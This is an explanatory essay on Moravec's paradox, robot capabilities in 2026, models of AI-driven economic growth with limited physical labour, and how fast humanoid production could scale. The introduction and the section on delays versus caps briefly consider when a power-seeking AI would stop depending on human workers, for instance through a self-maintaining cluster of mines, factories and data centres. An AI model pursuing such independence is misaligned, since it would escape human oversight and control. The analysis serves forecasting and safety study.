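# Moravec's paradox and robotics as a bottleneck on AI-driven growth and AI power

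## What Moravec's paradox says and how robotics could hold AI back

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, have proved easier for machines than tasks people find effortless, such as seeing, walking and handling objects. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The paradox matters more now that AI does a good deal of office work, because much of the economy still needs people or machines on site to do work such as building, repairing, nursing, farming and running chip factories. Some people conclude that robotics will be a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits total output however abundant other inputs become. They expect weak robots to slow AI-driven growth and to keep any AI that sought power dependent on human workers. Others answer that a sufficiently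 capable AI could direct human workers, run robots, and build them in large numbers within years.

### Moravec's observation and the argument from evolution

Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers comparatively easily, but that getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that disputes the idea, quotes the passage in full. He had learned this in the early 1970s while programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that the mainframe was hugely underpowered for even that basic function. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

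Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. He argued that the large parts of the human brain that handle sensing and movement encode a billion years of experience of surviving in the world. In his view, deliberate reasoning is a thin layer over this older, mostly unconscious machinery, and abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People perceive and move so well that they overlook how hard it is, and they think abstract thought is inherently hard because they are still beginners at it. *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person must concentrate to still the pool first, while a machine can use a shallow pan instead.

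In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) thinks this explanation captures something important but is incomplete. The age of a skill cannot fully explain the paradox, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do.

Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between AI systems to compute, data and algorithms, and Erdil extends the comparison to the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second. That is roughly 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, about the raw computing power of one H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Over the billion seconds or so before a person turns 30, the brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations of training. Leading AI systems already use at least as much training compute,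 and far more data. Erdil reasons that they would already be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, so the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some things.

The human genome holds around 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's connections would take perhaps 100 terabytes to store. Evolution therefore cannot have written a person's skills into the genes, and could only tune the brain's architecture, its way of learning and some instincts. Erdil expects the best tuning for skills that are both old and highly valuable for survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when other members of the species are bad at it. Human-style reasoning is too new for evolution to have tuned it as well.

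This also explains why the pattern seems paradoxical. Heavy selection for a skill leaves people nearly equal at it, and a skill that nearly everyone performs equally well looks easy. Erdil uses this idea to forecast automation. He expects machines to master a task sooner when there is a wider gap between the median person and the best performers after equal training. In December 2024 he therefore expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and digital art to be among the first tasks automated, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

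### Has anyone tested it?

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. Testing it would require sampling tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting one rating against the other. The essay says nobody has done this, and it attributes the apparent pattern to which tasks researchers find worth discussing. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. If researchers leave out the first group as dull and the second as hopeless, the remaining tasks will show a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

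The essay questions the evolutionary explanation just as strongly. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs reason well only in closed worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about open-ended matters needs common sense, which believers in the paradox also list as hard for machines. The paradox has already led people to misjudge the future, since computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

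The complaint about sampling undermines the paradox as a law covering every conceivable task. It does less damage to the economic argument, which concerns only tasks that people are paid to do, and few jobs involve tic-tac-toe or undeciphered scripts. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, comes closer to sampling that narrower set. He had AI models score 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations on four traits: how much human performance varies, how much digital data exists, how much tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how) the task needs, and how large the brain's algorithmic advantage is. Management, science and engineering jobs came out most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of how far language models could speed up each task. But both indexes rest largely on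 judgements about tasks rather than measurements of machines at work, so the test that the essay asks for is still missing.

The vision example is a strong objection to using the paradox for prediction, because it shows that a skill can be hard for machines for decades and then stop being hard within a couple of years. Erdil's forecast has still aged well, though he made it when language models were already strong, and it gave an order without dates. Despite the objection, the paradox describes paid work today and offers a fallible hint about which jobs machines will take over first, but it doesn't tell us how long the remaining jobs will take to automate.

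### The gap in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

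That could be because mathematics offers the instant, accurate feedback that law and medicine lack. But feedback is a weaker explanation for progress on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

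Robots have no comparable record. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February, on a scale from early research to production deployment. Only two reached the top grade: picking varied items in warehouses, with reliability above 99%, and underwater inspection. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom worked in the laboratory. Robots had barely begun to assemble IKEA furniture or cook simple meals. They do well where somebody can arrange the surroundings to suit them, or where small errors do no harm. For example, a robot can cross a room with an error of ten centimetres, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

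Results from the second half of the year fit the same pattern, with higher numbers. In July Xiaomi announced that its humanoid had reached a 98% success rate on some tasks in a car factory after four months of iteration, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Homes are harder for robots than factories. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids from the Californian company Figure, running its Helix 2.5 model, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole job. Without pretraining on a large dataset of human behaviour, the robots completed only 9%. Pretraining made a large difference, but the robots still failed 44% of trials.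 They were also slow. A video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) shows a robot taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

Specialist robot models handle unfamiliar situations badly. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several of them, without extra training, on manipulation tasks that require common sense, and none exceeded 30% on any task. Models with different designs failed in the same ways, perhaps because they had all learned from the same robot data. Developers do not claim otherwise, and Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which opened the company's latest models to outside developers in October, invites customers to upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application.

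Demonstration videos are a poor guide to what robots can do. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Black (2026) writes in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that a person with a remote control is usually operating the robot in staged demonstrations. Some companies are open about using human help. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, lets owners book a remote human expert for chores the robot can't manage.

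### Control, bodies and numbers

"Weak robotics" can mean that robots' control software is poor, that their bodies lack good enough hands, touch or durability, or that too few robots have been built. AGI, meaning here AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer, would affect each of these problems differently.

In 2026, the evidence changed most on **control**. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let a general AI model command a robot arm directly. The model used camera images, wrote code, moved the arm, checked the result and tried again. It had no demonstrations to learn from and no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. When a bottle was out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards itself. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials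 across 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 49 and 30 for two leading specialist models. The comparison slightly favours the system, because the researchers let it recover from controller errors that ended a rival's trial. Without those recoveries, it succeeded in 94 trials.

Swapping the model made the largest difference. On a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, the same set-up scored 35.2% with Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with the newer Opus 5.5. If that result holds up, progress in general AI is also progress in robot control, and the gap the paradox describes between reasoning and handling objects is smaller than it looked. Bagherieh and colleagues nonetheless call the method "not yet practical". A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, 211 of them spent waiting for the model. That delay is tolerable when putting lemons on a plate, but it makes the method far too slow for floppy materials that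 shift without warning.

AGI ought to ease this shortage almost by definition. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, is remote work, so an AI that could do all remote work could control a robot at least as well as a human operator can. How well a human operator can do this depends on the robot.

Robots' **bodies** are also a constraint. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom and about 17,000 touch sensors, by Newman's count. Some robot hands match it on individual attributes, but none matches it on all of them. Companies have packed thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but the sensors fail under heavy use. Touch is also central to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's doubts about humanoids. The Apple study shows that bodies start to limit performance as control improves. Of Opus 5.5's 206 failures on the standard version of the simulated benchmark,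 101 involved objects whose shape or weight kept the two-fingered gripper from picking them up with an ordinary grasp. AGI could design and simulate better hands, but somebody would still have to build prototypes and test them until they wear out, which takes as long as the materials take to fatigue.

The small **number** of robots is the limit that more thinking can least directly fix. Makers had shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in 2026 by the end of September, according to a Counterpoint Research count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Five million industrial robots are at work worldwide, but most follow scripts. Better control software could spread quickly to existing suitable machines. But building more machines requires factories, parts and metal, and AGI would have to rely on existing workers and equipment to produce them.

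### A delay or a cap, on growth or on power

A delay means that robots arrive later than AI that can do remote work, and some of the growth comes only once they do. A permanent cap means that physical work limits output indefinitely. Moravec expected a delay. In *The Universal Robot*, he predicted that a thousandfold rise in computer power would give robots the senses and movement of a reptile within a decade, with further advances over the following half-century. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast that cheap machines would have hardware to match the human brain in the 2020s. Erdil estimates that the hardware arrived roughly on time, though an H100 is not cheap. Robots have still not replaced plumbers, so computing power alone was a poor guide to when they would be able to do physical work.

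Moravec's paradox would imply a permanent limit on AI only if there were physical work that no machine could ever do. That seems unlikely, since evolution produced hands from ordinary matter. But a delay can limit AI as much as a permanent barrier while it lasts, and its length depends on the cause. A new model might solve a control problem in months, while a shortage of factories would take longer to fix.

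Weak robotics can also limit growth without limiting an AI's power, or the reverse. Growth depends on the total amount of physical work done, whether by robots or by people following an AI's instructions. Power, in the sense used here, depends on whether an AI could do without people's cooperation, so every essential job counts, however small. If robots did 95% of physical work and humans did the rest, including repairs to power stations, the economy might boom while the AI still depended on the repair crews. Conversely, a modest cluster of mines, factories and data centres that could maintain and expand itself without human labour would make an AI self-sufficient, even if people still did nearly all the physical work elsewhere.

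## How far an economy can grow when AI automates only remote work

Suppose AI could do all remote work while robots stayed as scarce and clumsy as they are now. Firms could have as many AI programmers and analysts as their computers could run, but no extra physical labor. Economic growth would then depend on how well additional remote work could substitute for physical work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more remote work can keep raising output while physical work stays fixed, but if it is below 1, the limited supply of physical work caps output.

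*Hardware and software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) gives a general reason to expect a cap. Its premise is that all production is physical action that somebody or something deliberately starts, so it needs both "hardware" (muscles, machines and computer chips) and "software" (human thought and AI). Neither group can replace the other, but components within each group can replace one another, as when robots replace muscles or AI replaces human thought. If this is right, a shortage of hardware will limit the gains from cheap AI until machines make up the shortfall.

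### Where physical work goes in models of AI growth

The best-known models of AI-driven growth mostly leave this shortage out. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. Cognitive tasks include whatever people could do remotely and whatever the brain does during on-site work. When a plumber mends a pipe, for example, inspecting it, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement all count as cognitive, and only the "pure physical labour" does not.

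The model in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has no separate input for that leftover physical labour. Production depends on capital, labour, computing power adjusted for the quality of algorithms, the level of automation and general productivity. Once AI can do every cognitive task, it in effect replaces all labour, including physical work such as plumbing. In a note, Davidson values the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks at $10 trillion a year, but concedes that this is a bit high because many tasks include physical labour.

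Physical limits enter the model through capital. Davidson assumes that machines and equipment perform a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. His "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about sixfold with unlimited AGI but no new capital. In a note in his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he puts the figure at about fourfold, with technology also held fixed. In both estimates, a shortage of equipment caps how far GDP can rise.

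Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model linking investment in computing to automation and growth, assumes that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour in every task, including physical ones. In the model, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Epoch AI lists the assumption as a limitation, since AI would probably need robots and other equipment, and says it leads to some unrealistic predictions. With the default settings, for instance, the world immediately spends a fifth of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI.

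Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) model tasks as differing only in complexity, with no distinction between manual and cognitive work. They expect that distinction to matter a great deal, but left it out because they had no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what robots need to do them. In an earlier review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but physical bottlenecks in production were among the open questions that kept them from being highly confident.

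GATE's growth rates apply to a world where robots no longer lag behind, so we can't use them to estimate growth while robots still do.

### Barnett's estimate

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) asked what would happen if AI automated only remote work. He had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of the tasks as remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

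He then combined the two kinds of work in a standard production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote work, N is work that people must do on site, and A is general productivity. The parameter α is the weight of remote work, which Barnett puts at 0.34. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

A, R and N all start at 1, so output does too. In his pessimistic case, Barnett chose σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1 and gives Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As R grows without limit and N stays at 1, 0.34/R approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level, so adding more AI programmers eventually raises output very little.

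But people whose jobs AI takes over can move to physical work. If half of them do, 17 of every 100 workers join the 66 already there, physical work rises by a factor of 1.26, and the cap rises to about 1.9. This is the basis for Barnett's statement that US GDP could double even on pessimistic assumptions.

In his optimistic case, the elasticity σ is 10 (ρ = 0.9), and a thousandfold rise in remote work multiplies output by about 300, even if no one changes jobs. The table applies the same formula to other elasticities, with physical work held fixed.

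| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the remote work | Output with unlimited remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 130 times | no limit |
| 4 | 240 times | no limit |
| 10 | 300 times | no limit |

The results depend almost entirely on σ and are most sensitive to it around 1. Raising σ from 0.8 to 2 changes the outcome from roughly a few decades' worth of ordinary growth to unprecedented growth. The share of remote work matters little by comparison when σ is low. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that jobs that can be done entirely from home account for 46% of US wages. Using 46% instead of 34% would raise the cap at σ = 0.5 only from 1.5 to 1.9.

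Davidson's assumptions about partial automation give a result similar to Barnett's pessimistic case. If AI automates a share x of tasks and all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, Davidson's formula puts output between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3 times its old level. If AI automates 34% of tasks, output is between 1.5 and 3.5 times its old level.

Barnett thinks GDP would very likely more than double and would probably rise tenfold. Over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means more than 25%. Supplying the remote work would take tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that ten billion of them would need the equivalent of 250 million H100 chips running at full efficiency, which he thinks possible in the early 2030s.

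### What the pandemic can tell us

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is the US economy in 2020. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from millions of people leaving the workforce. He argues that GDP should have fallen much further if remote and on-site work were poor substitutes. Fitting his formula to US data from 2008 onwards gave an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against putting much weight on the exact number.

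But most people who went home kept doing the same jobs. An accountant who does the same accounts at the kitchen table hasn't replaced any physical work. The episode would measure substitution only if people at home had made up for absent builders, cooks and nurses. A few did, such as doctors who saw patients by video, but GDP figures may have missed a loss of quality. The jobs that moved online were also the ones best suited to it, so they are weak evidence about the others. Government spending also supported output.

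Barnett considers a version of this objection, that output may have held up because many on-site tasks could always have been done remotely, and people did them in offices for a small gain in productivity. He replies that automation would still have a very large effect, because AI could then take over a bigger share of work. His reply supports a doubling of output but not a tenfold rise. At σ = 0.5, output can at most double if half of all work is remote, and remote work would have to make up 90% of the total for output to rise tenfold.

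Barnett's other evidence is indirect. A review of 682 estimates found that the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour is usually between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates. He uses this as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and in-person work, because graduates can often work from home. But surgeons are highly skilled and must work in person, while call-centre staff need no degree and can work anywhere. Skilled workers may therefore be able to replace some unskilled workers even where remote workers cannot replace in-person ones, such as surgeons.

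The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from food, which people can't replace with other goods beyond a certain point. σ could be even lower, since economists who study how firms buy parts and materials from one another often find elasticities close to zero. A car factory that runs out of tyres, for example, can't replace them with more paint. The evidence is therefore consistent with σ anywhere from well below 1 to about 4, which covers almost the whole table.

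### Why a high elasticity might not last

Even a reliable estimate of 10 would describe today's economy, which a thousandfold increase in remote work would change radically. A March 2025 reply to Barnett uses an imaginary economy with only two industries, accounting and bricklaying, to show how much this could matter.

Both industries use remote and physical work, with remote work making up 75% of costs in accounting and 25% in bricklaying. Within each industry, remote work can hardly replace physical work (an elasticity of 0.01), but customers switch very easily between the two products (an elasticity of 44). The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of these two elasticities and starts at about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case.

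When remote work becomes cheap, accounting becomes cheap too, customers switch to it, and output rises quickly. But accounting still needs some physical work, such as building maintenance. Once every bricklayer has moved into physical work for accounting firms, no more workers are available to move, so the elasticity falls towards 0.01 and output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level. This limit arises because physical work starts at 58% of all costs but makes up only 25% of accounting's costs, so moving all of it into accounting can multiply output by roughly 58/25.

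An elasticity of 44 means that customers treat a wall and a set of accounts as almost interchangeable, which is absurd as a description of real demand. With less extreme numbers, an elasticity of 10 and accounting that is 99% remote, output still rises about fiftyfold. The example therefore proves that growth could stall despite a high initial elasticity, but not that it would. It still seriously weakens the optimistic case, because Barnett needs σ to stay high across a thousandfold change in remote work, and his data come from a period when remote work changed by a tiny fraction of that.

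### Weak links and who gets paid

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. They model production as a chain of essential tasks, so total output depends on the weakest link. Machines and people can replace each other within a task, but a surplus in one task can't make up for a shortage in another.

They first apply this to American history. The productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people and all other sources of productivity combined. Automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the private business sector would have had almost no productivity growth through 2023. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but the remaining human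 tasks would have held output back.

Their model projects that growth will speed up slowly. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. They also compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people keep a small set of tasks forever. Income eventually becomes infinite in the first and grows slowly in the second, but output per person is much the same in both for 75 years.

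These figures contradict Barnett's less directly than they seem to, because he asks what would follow if AI had already automated all remote work, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the historical pace of automation. If AI takes over remote work within a few years, their 4% is too low because it assumes slower automation, even if they are right about weak links. They also describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much each industry had automated. The idea of weak links is more reliable than the dates, and it applies to any task that AI can't do, physical or not.

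The elasticity also determines how labour income is divided. If remote work rises a thousandfold, physical workers are paid according to what they add to output, and AI workers' earnings count as labour income, then in Barnett's formula physical workers receive over 99% of labour income at σ = 0.5 and less than 1% at σ = 10. Their wages rise in both cases, but more when the economy stalls at σ = 0.5 (to about 2.3 times their original level) than when it grows 300-fold at σ = 10 (to about 1.8 times).

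Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, looks at the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1, which keeps each kind of work's share of income constant. The economist Pascual Restrepo had argued that if AGI can do any job given enough computing power, wages will come to match the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income will shrink towards zero. Bara adds physical tasks that take far more computing to automate. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, workers keep a fixed share of income permanently.

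But the result depends entirely on that "if", and Bara's own numerical example drops it. In the example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and labour's share falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. His figure for physical work comes to nearly 3 × 10^17 operations a second, about thirty times the top of Erdil's range for the entire human brain. Since the brain can do both kinds of work with far less computing, a lack of computing is unlikely to be what delays the automation of physical work for 92 years. A shortage of capable robot bodies is a more likely cause, but Bara's model doesn't include it.

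### Getting more physical work out of people

All these caps depend on how much physical work gets done, and AI might raise that amount before there are many robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen through AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work while following real-time instructions from AI. A novice wearing a camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler with an expert AI watching every step. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance would double what each worker produces, better-run firms would triple output, and people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce.

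The estimated doubling of output per worker amounts to bringing average workers up to the standard of very good ones. This is most plausible where average workers lack knowledge, such as which valve to close or why a motor is overheating. Instructions help much less where the work depends on steady hands or physical strength. Erdil's account of Moravec's paradox also suggests a limit, because if evolution has left people nearly equal at basic movement, the average person has little to gain by copying the best. However, guidance could more than double output if a few workers are many times better than average and AI can explain their advantage.

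A tripling from better-run firms is harder to accept in full. The best firms have better methods, which AI could spread quickly, but they also tend to have newer machines, better suppliers and better staff. An AI manager can't install a new production line. The gain from better staff is already included in the first factor, so multiplying the two factors counts some of it twice.

Barnett's figures suggest that displaced remote workers would not be enough to double the physical workforce. If all of them took up physical work, it would grow by half, and if only half of them did, by about a quarter. To double it, many people who now work on site but do little manual work, such as managers and receptionists, would also have to switch to physical work. That could happen if AI took over the thinking in their jobs as well. But the new workers would need tools and somewhere to work, and many former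 office workers might refuse or be unable to do physical work.

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to "about tenfold". If the gains from guidance and management are halved, and half of the displaced remote workers move, the product is 1.5 × 2 × 1.26, or a little under 4. Even that would raise the cap on output considerably in Barnett's pessimistic case. At σ = 0.5 the cap rises in proportion to physical work, so output could reach nearly 6 times its starting level instead of 1.5 times.

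Barnett's formula has no separate term for equipment, but four times as much physical work would require more trucks, cranes and machine tools. In Davidson's takeoff model, output can rise to only four to six times its old level until firms build more capital, however much cognitive work AI does. A tenfold rise would therefore require years of construction as well as good instructions from AI. People following those instructions could do much of the construction, including building the first large robot factories.

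## How soon advanced AI could have enough working robots

Those first robot factories would be of little use without a robot that AGI could control and whose body was good enough for the work. After that, the pace would depend on how many robots factories could make and how soon those robots could help make more.

### Could AGI do physical work with the robots people can build?

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate robots. The essay summarises a longer series on how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder points out that remote work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job. People with those skills can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and skilfully within months, and he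 expects the same of AGI. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work.

The Apple study supports the point about learning on the job, but its AI model was far too slow to catch a slipping bottle. Binder answers that large models can leave fine movements to smaller, faster ones, as some robot companies already do, and that future models may run much faster than people think.

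How good robot bodies need to be depends on the work they do. Binder considers only the work needed to build more machines, which leaves out waiters, doctors and teachers. He used US government data to estimate what an economy would look like if it made little besides machinery, metals, energy and buildings. He then sorted its workers' tasks by what it would take to automate them.

| What the task needs | Share of labour | How AGI could do it |
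|---|---|---|
| No body | Over half | Do the paperwork and coordination remotely, or drop tasks that an automated plant doesn't need |
| Operating a machine | 6% | Take over the controls of vehicles and cranes |
| Perception | 8% | Read fixed sensors or send a cheap drone |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Use robots with arms and grippers |

The shares are rough because he sorted the tasks himself. About half of the dexterous work takes place in factories, which engineers can arrange to suit robots. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, where breakdowns vary and the faulty part is often hard to reach.

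Most of the disagreement concerns that dexterous third. Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos of people, as Figure and Tesla hope, because video leaves out touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had learned how to record those signals and keep the parts that matter. Telephone engineers, for example, knew which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has learned to do the same for touch. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors, and no technology can record what they sense and play it back.

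Brooks describes a Swedish laboratory demonstration in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. The more recent home trials of Figure's robots are a weak test of his argument, because a robot can fold a towel by sight with a simple pinching grip.

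Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that robot hands are weak. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, a leading five-fingered design, only 4. The article predicts that AI will speed up the search for better artificial muscles and skin, but won't replace physical experiments. Letting AI pilot the robots directly, as a commenter suggested, would help with the lack of training data but not with the weakness of the hands.

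Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but doubts that industry needs one that does. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Engineers can bolt a welding torch onto a robot's arm, and they can design new equipment with connectors that machines can easily join. The match demonstration partly supports him, because the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still do as much in a year, because it could work more than four times as many hours. But the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand, which gave her an advantage over most robots.

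He concedes that today's robots would probably be unable to do a few per cent of tasks, even with AGI controlling them. The hardest are jobs people do by feel where they can't see, such as reaching a fastener inside a cabinet, and routing floppy things, such as the bundles of wire in a car. Robots could do a larger group of tasks, but only awkwardly, in workplaces built for human hands. The "few per cent" is a guess, and he didn't grade construction tasks one by one. His case is strongest for new factories, where engineers can remove the need for dexterity, and weakest for repairs to old equipment.

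### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

Even if a good robot design existed, the world would be short of robots for years. In the Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

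Growth has continued since. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Nobody has an exact count. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

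Precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the part most likely to run short. Denain and Rivière assume that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, the two types in shortest supply. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the 2025 output. In practice, fewer could be built because other machines need the same gears.

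Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers built hands this complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. If Brooks is right that useful robots need much better hands, such robots will probably be harder to mass-produce.

Factories are a smaller obstacle. Builders can finish one in six to nine months in China but need two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

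They then suppose that robots become capable of most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Past surges in demand, such as the one for American fighter planes in the Second World War, suggest a higher range of 10 to 30 million, but that range doesn't account for where the gears would come from.

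Ten million robots working round the clock, each as fast as a person, would do the work of roughly 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so humans would still do nearly all of it. But 40 million is hundreds of times the staff needed to assemble 10 million humanoids a year, so robots could take over robot assembly long before they replaced most workers elsewhere. Mines, steelworks and parts suppliers would need many more workers than assembly.

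Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run everything, and largely set aside robots building robots. Both choices make their estimates cautious for a world with AGI. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd is much more optimistic. He thinks converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer. Car factories would supply buildings and assembly lines but wouldn't solve the gear shortage. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which would take 2,000 years to make at the current rate.

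### How quickly could robots multiply?

Production could rise much faster once robots help make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion, in which physical growth accelerates as automated factories and robots build more of both. They measure its speed by the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots takes to double.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, bases one estimate of how fast robots could multiply on a US manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much work by running day and night, and AI could double that if it controlled the robot as skilfully as the best workers control their own bodies. The robot's work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. If all the proceeds went into new robots, their number could double in that time.

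They think five months is too short. A robot's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, the owner would have to build a second factory and recover its cost ten times as fast. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, rather than the one to two years it takes now. Accounting for both raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve the cost of making a robot, which would bring the doubling time back to about a year.

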